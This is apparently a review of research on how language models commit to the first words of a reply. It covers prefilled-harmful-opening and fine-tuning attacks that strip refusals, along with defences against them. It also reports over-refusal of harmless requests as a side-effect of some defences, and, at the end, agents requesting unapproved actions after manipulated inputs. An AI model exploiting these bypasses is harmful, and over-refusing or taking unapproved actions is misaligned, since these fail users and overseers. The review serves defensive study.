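Qi and colleagues suggest why safety training mainly affects the first words of a reply. People don't write example replies that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so a model rarely sees that pattern. Reinforcement learning scores replies the model has written, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

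Ordinary text usually continues as it began, so a reply that has started to comply tends to keep complying, and one that opens with an apology tends to go on to refuse. This happens even in models without safety training. When researchers made such versions of Llama-2 and Gemma begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma.

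The weakness is that a reply may open with the start of a harmful answer. The safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as more of a harmful answer was supplied in advance. An attacker may be able to write this opening directly, if the software allows it, or find an input that makes it more likely. Sampling many replies to the same request can also produce such an opening by chance.

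Further training can quickly remove the protection for the same reason. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing those early predictions, the same kind of attack produced harmful replies only 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

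Later models had the same problem. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that starting a reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time when the reply started with 100 such tokens.

### A correct reading and a harmful reply

Causal attention helps separate the two kinds of commitment. A model may refuse a plainly worded request when it writes its own opening, but comply when the opening is written for it. Because the request comes before the opening, the model's states for the request are the same in both cases. Those states contain what the model needs in order to refuse, but the reply no longer depends on it enough. In the deer sentence, by contrast, later text goes wrong because it draws on states that hold a mistaken reading.

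Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal states still indicate harm while the model is complying with a harmful request. They interrupted replies at many points and inserted the template tokens that normally introduce a reply. A probe on the states of those tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, better than a probe on the last word the model had written.

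The 99.5% result doesn't show that the model recognised the harm before it complied, because the probe had access to the harmful reply as well as the request. The conversations included disguised requests, and in a two-dimensional projection of the model's states, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart just after the request and became easier to separate as the reply grew. The model may therefore misread a disguised request first and become committed to its reply afterwards. Misreading and commitment are easiest to distinguish when the request is plainly worded.

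### When reasoning models settle on refusal

A reasoning model has time to reconsider before it replies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether this reasoning affects refusal. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, four open models each wrote five pieces of reasoning, then five replies based on each piece. Replies based on the same reasoning agreed much more than replies based on different reasoning about the same request, so the request alone did not always determine the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of the compliance score (which runs from 0 to 1) was only 0.003 once the reasoning was fixed.

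To find out when the outcome was determined, the researchers picked requests where it depended heavily on the model's reasoning, then restarted the models after each sentence of that reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one sentence was often enough to determine the outcome. For one request, an opening sentence led to an average compliance score of 0.98 over 15 runs, while another with nearly the same meaning led to 0.00. Both sentences named the crime in question, so missing the topic can't explain the compliance. The outcome formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety rules, whereas the DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's output and has no documented safety training of its own.

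Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found even less room for a model to change its decision. They gave four open reasoning models thousands of harmful and harmless requests and trained a probe on the models' internal state at the first reasoning token. The probe predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, although the token itself predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the input.

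Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning short at various points and drew eight replies from each. With q as the share of refusals, they measured disagreement as:

4q(1 − q)

This score is 1 when half the replies refuse and 0 when all eight refuse or all eight comply. It would average 0.875 if each reply were equally likely to refuse or comply. Every model scored below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning, so in these models refusal is usually determined between the end of the request and the end of the first fifth of the reasoning.

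The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined requests chosen because their outcomes varied, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all requests, including many where there may have been little to reconsider. Also, being able to predict an outcome with a probe doesn't show that the outcome was already fixed. Both studies found that the early part of the reasoning matters most.

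The reasoning often looks more thoughtful than this, with between 15% and 34% of the pieces switching from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of replies already went one way, and most switches had no measurable effect on the reply. A sentence doubting a request is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse. The minority that had an effect nearly always moved the reply in the direction they implied, so some reconsideration is genuine.

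Turning reasoning on did not change the usual outcome for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it did, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmless and harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

### Wrong answers that models do not take back

Models also stick to what they have written when there is no attacker and no harm. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three open models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept only wrong answers that the model could identify as wrong. For example, a model that named Hillary Clinton also had to say, when asked separately, that she was born somewhere else. They then placed each wrong answer at the start of the reply and let the model continue.

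| Wrong answers taken back (%) | Questions about people's birthplaces and the like | Questions about celebrities' children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13.2 | 1.5 |

Between 77% and 99% of the answers the models took back really were wrong, so they were not retracting at random.

Yang and Jia trained a probe on unrelated true and false answers to measure what they call the model's momentary belief. The probe was poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would retract. Shifting the model's internal state at the answer's last token towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, right or wrong, and shifting it towards "true" brought retractions close to zero. The shift worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing after its answer.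 Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to one kind of question, but after only 0.2% when its state was shifted towards "false".

This differs from shallow safety, where a signal of harm can remain readable while the model complies with a harmful request. Here the models' states mostly marked the wrong answer as true at that moment, even though the models could produce the right fact when asked separately, so the failure is closer to a wrong reading. In both cases, however, the model has information that counts against what it has written and continues anyway. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often retract answers.

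### Training on recoveries

The most direct repair is to give models examples of the missing pattern. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal followed the request as usual. The other half of the time, it followed the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k anywhere from 1 to 100, and training raised:

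P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

The researchers mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier replies to keep its other behavior the same. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful when part of a harmful answer had already been written.

| Tokens already in place | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
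| After recovery training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The retraining lowered the quality of the model's answers only slightly. Judges preferred the original model's answers to an older model's 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time. The training also helped, though less, against an attack that automatically searches for an effective input, cutting its success rate on the same 330 requests from 36.5% to 18.4%.

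All four lengths in the table fall within the 100 tokens used in training. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with the same kind of training, it refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer in only 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. The original Gemma refused in at most 1.3%, so the training carried over to greater depths, but far from completely. Its effect was also fragile, as fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions cut refusals after 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

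Reordering the training may also extend its effect further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeats the token-by-token test on three models and reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

### Checking again in the middle of a reply

Any-Depth Alignment gives a model more chances to refuse during a reply, without changing its weights. Safety training has taught the model to refuse just after the template tokens that introduce its reply, so Zhang and colleagues insert those tokens again during the reply, for example every 100 tokens. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If they contain a refusal, the system stops the reply and shows the refusal instead. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the reply. The other version generates no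 extra text and uses a probe on the inserted tokens to decide whether to stop.

With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the first version made Gemma-2-9B refuse in 79% to 94% of cases, and the second in nearly 100%. The first version also restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%. The probe version cut the success rate of four existing attacks on Gemma from above 50% to 2%. Those attacks predate the method, so they were not designed to hide harm from the probe.

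The probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is, whereas a separate classifier needed nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens. The probe check wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, not counting Gemma's own refusals. Without the check, Gemma refused 14% of the same requests. Some harmful text can reach the user before the next check.

### Deleting the harmful part

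Stopping a long reply because of one bad passage wastes the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete the passage and carry on. The model writes a signal that gives the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove, and software deletes those tokens from what the user sees. The tokens stay in the model's context, so the method corrects the visible reply without erasing the model's internal states for the deleted text.

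Training begins with 300,000 examples, which the researchers made by inserting harmful passages into safe answers. Reinforcement learning follows, with a second language model as critic. A reply earns 1 point if it was safe from the start or if a good correction made it safe. It loses 1 point for an uncorrected violation, 0.5 for an unnecessary deletion and 0.2 for a failed correction.

Training reduced the share of harmful replies to a set of harmful requests from 24–28% to 1–2%. For attacks that place harmful text in the middle of a reply, the share fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. When the researchers blocked the deletion signal in one trained model, its share of harmful replies to the harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, so most of the benefit came from deletion rather than better first attempts. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Training took about 800 GPU hours per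 model, and the software has to delay showing a little text so that it can still remove that text if needed.

Sel and colleagues also report large gains against two other kinds of attack, but that comparison is hard to interpret. All four baseline figures are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas Sel and colleagues' other experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

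### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

If the outcome is often settled early in the reasoning, a repair that starts with the reply may come too late. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. A separate guard model labels each token as the model reasons. If the reasoning becomes unsafe, the system stores the text up to and including the first unsafe token. Later, the model continues from that text and is rewarded if its final reply is safe and, for harmless requests, also helpful. New failures replace the oldest ones, so the model practises on mistakes it still makes.

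Reinforcement learning with stored failures raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe replies to the disguised requests in WildJailbreak from 56.0% to 95.1%. The same training without stored failures reached 82.8%, and a method that starts from fixed unsafe text reached 80.2%. The model's mathematics scores did not fall. Results were much weaker when the reasoning drifted gradually towards harm. One DeepSeek model replied safely in only 23.5% of these cases and another in 37%, though both had scored zero before. The method also depends on the guard model, because it can't store a failure that the guard misses.

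After Self-ReSET training, Qwen3-8B refused 3.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 1.2%. The increase may be larger on other harmless requests. When trained with another method, STAR-1, Qwen3-8B refused 12.4% of XSTest in the same comparison, but 45.5% of the harmless requests that Ri and colleagues used. Ri and colleagues did not test Self-ReSET, but they found that nine other defences mostly reduced one error, either complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, while increasing the other. With one of these defences, Qwen3-8B's rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but its rate of refusing harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

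### Models that fill in words out of order

Diffusion language models start with a reply made entirely of blanks, predict a word for every blank at once, fill in some of the blanks, and repeat. The first word they fill in may therefore be anywhere in the reply, rather than always at the start, and words can depend on what comes after them as well as before.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used this to separate early timing from early position. They fixed a short phrase of agreement at different places in the blank reply before two safety-trained diffusion models began generating. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to harmful requests.

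| Place of the phrase | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Start of the reply | 93.9 | 74.1 |
| A quarter of the way in | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7 | 5.1 |

A phrase filled in at an early step weakened safety even when it appeared late in the reply, though much less in Dream. Wang and colleagues call this shallow-step alignment. When a model fills in words out of order, safety therefore still depends on the first words of the reply, but also on the words filled in first. A model that can return to any position could in principle replace a bad opening, but the standard procedure never changes a word it has filled in.

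The models often came close to refusing before they gave an unsafe reply. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies and 96% of Dream's, a word associated with refusal was at some point the model's top choice for one of the first 16 positions, but the models filled it in only 4.1% and 2.0% of the time. These signals lasted an average of 7.4 steps in LLaDA's unsafe replies and 21.3 in its safe ones. The 96% is probably too high because the list of refusal words for Dream includes "information" and "Important".

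The proposed repair fills in a refusal word once the signal has stayed strong for three steps. It needs no training and barely affected accuracy on other tasks. On one set of harmful requests, unsafe replies fell from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream. These reductions are modest given how common the signals were.

### Who can still write the start of a reply

Anthropic used to recommend that developers write the first words of Claude's reply, which its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presents as a way to skip preambles or enforce a format. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of software for AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support this, whether developers reach them through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Trying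 it on Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

Anthropic also restricts changes to earlier parts of a conversation. Under the policy in its *Preserved thinking*, developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 can't edit the context around a record of the model's reasoning. The stated purpose is to stop others from training their own models on Claude's output, but the rule also makes it harder to pass off inserted text as the model's own words.

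These rules apply only to Claude, and services from OpenAI or Google may differ. The rules also don't block indirect routes, since an input can still make a compliant opening more likely. Anyone who runs an open model can write as much of its reply as they like and switch off checks such as Any-Depth Alignment.

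## Requests clarified in a later turn

A model can misread a whole request as well as a word or a sentence, and the user may notice only after the model has answered. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help with a memo for tomorrow's "review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting and writes a confident, strategic memo. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant accepts the correction and adds the causes, but the memo still sounds like a pitch to the board.

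Ding found that a date can still have some influence on a model's next word after the text has explicitly corrected it. Lin and colleagues looked for the same effect in whole pieces of work.

### The same information in a different order

The tests used two Google models from 2025, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and mainly 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each task had three versions: the full request, the clarification followed by the ambiguous request, and the ambiguous request followed later by the clarification. All three have the same content, but only the third invites a wrong first reading, just as only one clause order does in the deer sentence. The table gives the percentage of successful answers.

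| | Full request | Clarified first | Ambiguous first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54.2 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.3 | 55.4 | 45.7 |

Pro scored 7.2 points lower and Flash 9.7 points lower when the ambiguous request came before the clarification than when it came after. Both models also scored lower with the clarification first than with the full request, even though they had no earlier misreading to revise. This second gap accounts for about two fifths of the total drop from the full-request score.

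Lin and colleagues accept that order can matter for other reasons, such as a model giving too much weight to the latest message. That simple bias should have helped here, because the clarification came last in the version with the worst results. But a model might have focused on the clarification and neglected the original request. Pro followed the user's explicit constraints about 74% of the time in every version, which is some evidence against such neglect.

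### Traces of the old reading

Lin and colleagues also had Gemini-2.5-Pro score how much wording, content or structure each final answer kept from the old reading. They call these traces contamination. The values are scores, not percentages, and a higher score means stronger traces. The first two columns of this table come from conversations where the ambiguous request came first, and the last two come from a separate test of how models respond to corrections.

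| | Success (%) | Trace score | Acknowledged the correction (%) | Acted on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3 | 0.125 | 84.0 | 94.3 |
| Planning | 37.5 | 0.141 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| Coding | 24.4 | 0.256 | 93.5 | 86.4 |

Coding had about twice the trace score of writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that a writer can fix a wrong assumption by changing a few sentences, while in a program the assumption determines the inputs, the data layout and the order of steps, on which everything else depends. This explanation is plausible, but they also say that structural traces in code are especially hard to measure. The low success rate in coding is weaker evidence, since the coding tasks may have been harder.

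In coding, the models acknowledged corrections 7.1 points more often than they acted on them. In writing they did the reverse, often making the change without mentioning it. Across all tasks, the gap was 2.5 points for Pro and −3.3 for Flash, so the models showed no general tendency to acknowledge a correction and then ignore it. These gaps are differences between averages, so they don't show how many individual answers acknowledged a correction without acting on it.

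When the models had the ordinary conversation history, only 1.2% of answers showed strong traces (a score of 2 or more), although more than half of the answers were unsuccessful. Most of those failures must therefore have had another cause or involved only slight traces.

### A Bayesian definition of early collapse

Lin and colleagues call this failure "early posterior collapse". In their account, an assistant should keep a probability for each reading of the request and update it by Bayes' rule when the user clarifies:

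P(reading | conversation, clarification) ∝ P(clarification | reading, conversation) × P(reading | conversation)

Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to a memo being for the board and 0.4 to it being for engineers (all the numbers here are invented). The user then writes that the memo is for engineers. The probability of that message is 0.5 if the memo is for engineers and 0.01 if it is for the board, perhaps because the user mixed up two documents. Multiplying each initial probability by the probability of the message gives 0.006 for the board and 0.2 for engineers, so the probability that the memo is for the board falls to 0.006/0.206, or about 3%.

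Suppose the assistant had initially given the board reading a probability of 0.999, although nothing in the conversation justified that confidence. The products would be 0.00999 and 0.0005, so the board reading would still have a probability of about 95% after the same message. If the starting probability were exactly 1, no message could change it.

Under the formal definition, collapse occurs when the assistant acts as if it settled on one reading too soon and the contradicted reading still has some weight in its output after the clarification. Lin and colleagues infer that weight from the traces rather than measuring it inside the model, so it can't independently explain the traces. A single probability also describes the memo poorly, because an assistant that was 95% sure of the board reading should keep writing for the board, whereas the models usually acknowledged the correction and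 changed their answers.

A simpler explanation may be that the model edits its earlier answer. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) supports this with dialogues about videos, in which models gave wrong answers before they had all the clues. For three models, removing or hiding their earlier replies led to about the same accuracy as having the user point out the errors. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7% when it was told to ignore its earlier answers.

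### Summaries, rebuilding and asking first

Developers often try to help a model keep track of a conversation by summarising it or maintaining a record of what the user wants. Lin and colleagues tested several such methods.

| | Success (%) | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary history | 43.2 | 0.177 |
| Summary | 48.7 | 0.228 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3 | 0.182 |
| Record of a single current state | 44.6 | 0.295 |

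Summaries improved success but also increased the traces. Lin and colleagues suggest that a summary can preserve what the user said but omit that something was still undecided. In a separate analysis, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled, but only 5% gave the wrong reading, so this can explain only part of the increase. Asking the models to list several possible readings raised the trace score to 1.029. Listing readings evidently doesn't help much unless the model also drops the ones the user has ruled out.

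An explicit instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer worked better. It raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and reduced the trace score from 0.100 to zero. Lin and colleagues then compared four ways of handling an ambiguous request:

| | Committed to a wrong reading (%) | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0 | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3 | 0.82 |
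| Ask first | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then write from the clarified request | 0 | 0 |

These tests were very small, with 200 trials across all interventions. The zeros for wrong commitments were also almost guaranteed, because a model that asks a question instead of answering has not yet committed to anything. The drop in traces from 0.40 to zero is more informative, because it suggests asking works best when the model then starts afresh.

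Lin and colleagues present the interventions as checks on their explanation rather than a finished remedy. They also want replications with other model families and human judges. Both would help, especially because Gemini-2.5-Pro judged its own answers as well as Flash's.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn to each of 15 models. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he wants and how fast they melt. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording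 involved in splitting the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

The models mostly became less reliable rather than less capable. Their best runs were about 16% worse, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. In coding and mathematics, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is consistent with early answers causing later mistakes, but the two groups of conversations may also have contained different problems.

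Restating every piece of the instruction at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when given the full instruction at the start. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect everything they have said and start a new conversation.

These simulated users added details without correcting the model's wrong assumptions. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the main problem is a mismatch between what users say and how models interpret it, rather than a lack of ability in the models. Rewriting the users' input to clarify their intentions recovered much of the lost performance.

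Newer models cope quite well when a user changes only a detail. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested conversations in which the user revises details, for example by replacing New York with Brooklyn, or moves on to a related task. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in per cent.

| | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
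| Whole request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task changed | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |

Revising details lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on software repair. This is evidence against a general inability to abandon what the user said first. It does not directly test Lin and colleagues' claim, because the first value was unambiguous and the scoring checked only whether the final answer was right. Changing the task lowered accuracy more. For database queries, restating the current request at every turn raised accuracy after such changes from 65% to 75%, still below 80%.

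### Settling early without being wrong

A model has to settle on a reading eventually, and an early choice may be right. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) call commitment premature only if it prevents a useful revision. They studied agents, which are models that work through a task by using tools such as a search function. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 questions ten times and compared its internal states across the runs. When the states were more alike at the fourth step, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35).

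Much of this similarity arose because the agents had read the same documents. It also didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Similarity averaged 0.903 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs more alike than adding filler text of the same length did, but it didn't make them more accurate.

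Mehta and Datta observed no agent rejecting a correction, but their design could not have shown one because it compares separate runs rather than tracking changes within a single run. The study therefore doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, but it does show that early stability is poor evidence of a mistake.

Wrong answers also don't always begin with an early commitment. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) separated failures in which a model commits to a wrong path from those in which it stays uncertain throughout. The first part of the reasoning should predict failure better than the whole when the model commits, and the whole should predict it better when the model stays uncertain. One of these patterns held up in 20 of 23 combinations of model and task. The questions involved no later corrections, so the study can't show which kind of failure a clarification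 would repair.

### Giving up an answer that was right

Models can also revise too much. When Park and colleagues withdrew a reason for choosing a candidate, models did far better if the choice had to change than if another reason still supported the original choice. A model that kept its first answer would show the opposite pattern.

The same imbalance appeared in FOLIO, a set of logic problems, where accuracy was 81.3% when the answer should change and 30.9% when it should stay. The imbalance was reversed in bAbI, which asks models to keep track of events in short stories. Accuracy there was 56.4% when the answer should change and 64.5% when it should stay. Whether models change their answers too readily or too reluctantly therefore depends partly on the task.

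These results may conflict less with Lin and colleagues' than they appear to. Replacing one candidate's name with another takes a single word, while rebuilding a program takes hundreds, so a model could change short answers too readily and long ones too little. In both cases it would react to the correction without working out again what the remaining information implies. Neither study tested this explanation.

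Asking models to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy on answers that should not change by only 3.2 points on average. Training on examples produced average gains of 31 to 53 points on the kind of task the models had practised. Models trained on the candidate task gained only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so they may have learned the pattern of one task rather than a general way to revise.

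### Mistakes that have already had effects

An agent's misreading can also change things outside the conversation, and rebuilding the answer does not undo those changes. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. The models got 66% of the next few entries right after a note stating the error and the right value, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the right value but left the wrong one in the plan, the models got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history.

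Newer models can use an honest correction well, but a tidy history can hide unfinished work. The two edits differed in other ways, including who appeared to have supplied the value, and most runs reached their step limit.

Later conclusions may also depend on the original mistake. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026) studied assistants that store interpretations of what a user is looking at. In 117 cases where the stored history had led to an error, correcting the most relevant entry fixed 41% of them, and deleting it fixed 26%. *DeepRewind* (2026) proposes recording which claims, plans and draft passages depend on each early commitment, so that a research agent can undo only those when the commitment fails.

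### What an attacker could gain

The tasks in *Clarification Is Not Correction* were harmless, and the worst outcome was a poor memo, plan or program. No one got an answer that the model would have refused to give if asked plainly.

If a model keeps its harmless first reading of a request after a later turn makes the request harmful, it might not refuse, but its answer should also follow the harmless reading and so be less useful to an attacker. The attack would work only if the model used the old reading to decide whether to refuse and the new one to write its answer. The early-check explanation requires the same split for single words. Lin and colleagues did not measure refusals, so this remains an inference.

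Attackers might also exploit over-revision. If a model had several good reasons to refuse a request and someone withdrew one of them, the model might stop refusing even though the others still held. This is also a guess, because Park and colleagues tested only harmless questions with a fixed set of answers.

The demonstrated harm is mostly that agents fail at tasks. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched automatically for user behaviours that would make an agent fail at a task it could still complete. Task scores fell in all 28 combinations of agent and subject, by a median of 22.9 points. However, a user gains little by sabotaging their own assistant, and these behaviours included much besides ambiguity.

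False information from elsewhere is a more realistic threat. Pakhomov and colleagues showed agents a report that a database change had succeeded when it had not. The agents completed 28% of their tasks, compared with 45% when the report correctly said the change had failed. The researchers planted the reports themselves, but anyone able to falsify a tool's output could do the same. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that a manipulated post an agent read in the background influenced its work on a user's next task. This finding does not show how well a later correction would undo that influence.

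Clearing the conversation history may not be enough after such manipulation. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents that had been through misleading conversations made 62 of 120 later decisions correctly when they kept the history and 57 of 120 when they started with a clean one. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the result does not support clearing the history as a general fix. With either history, every coordinating agent also requested an action that no one had approved, even when the evidence supported its decision.
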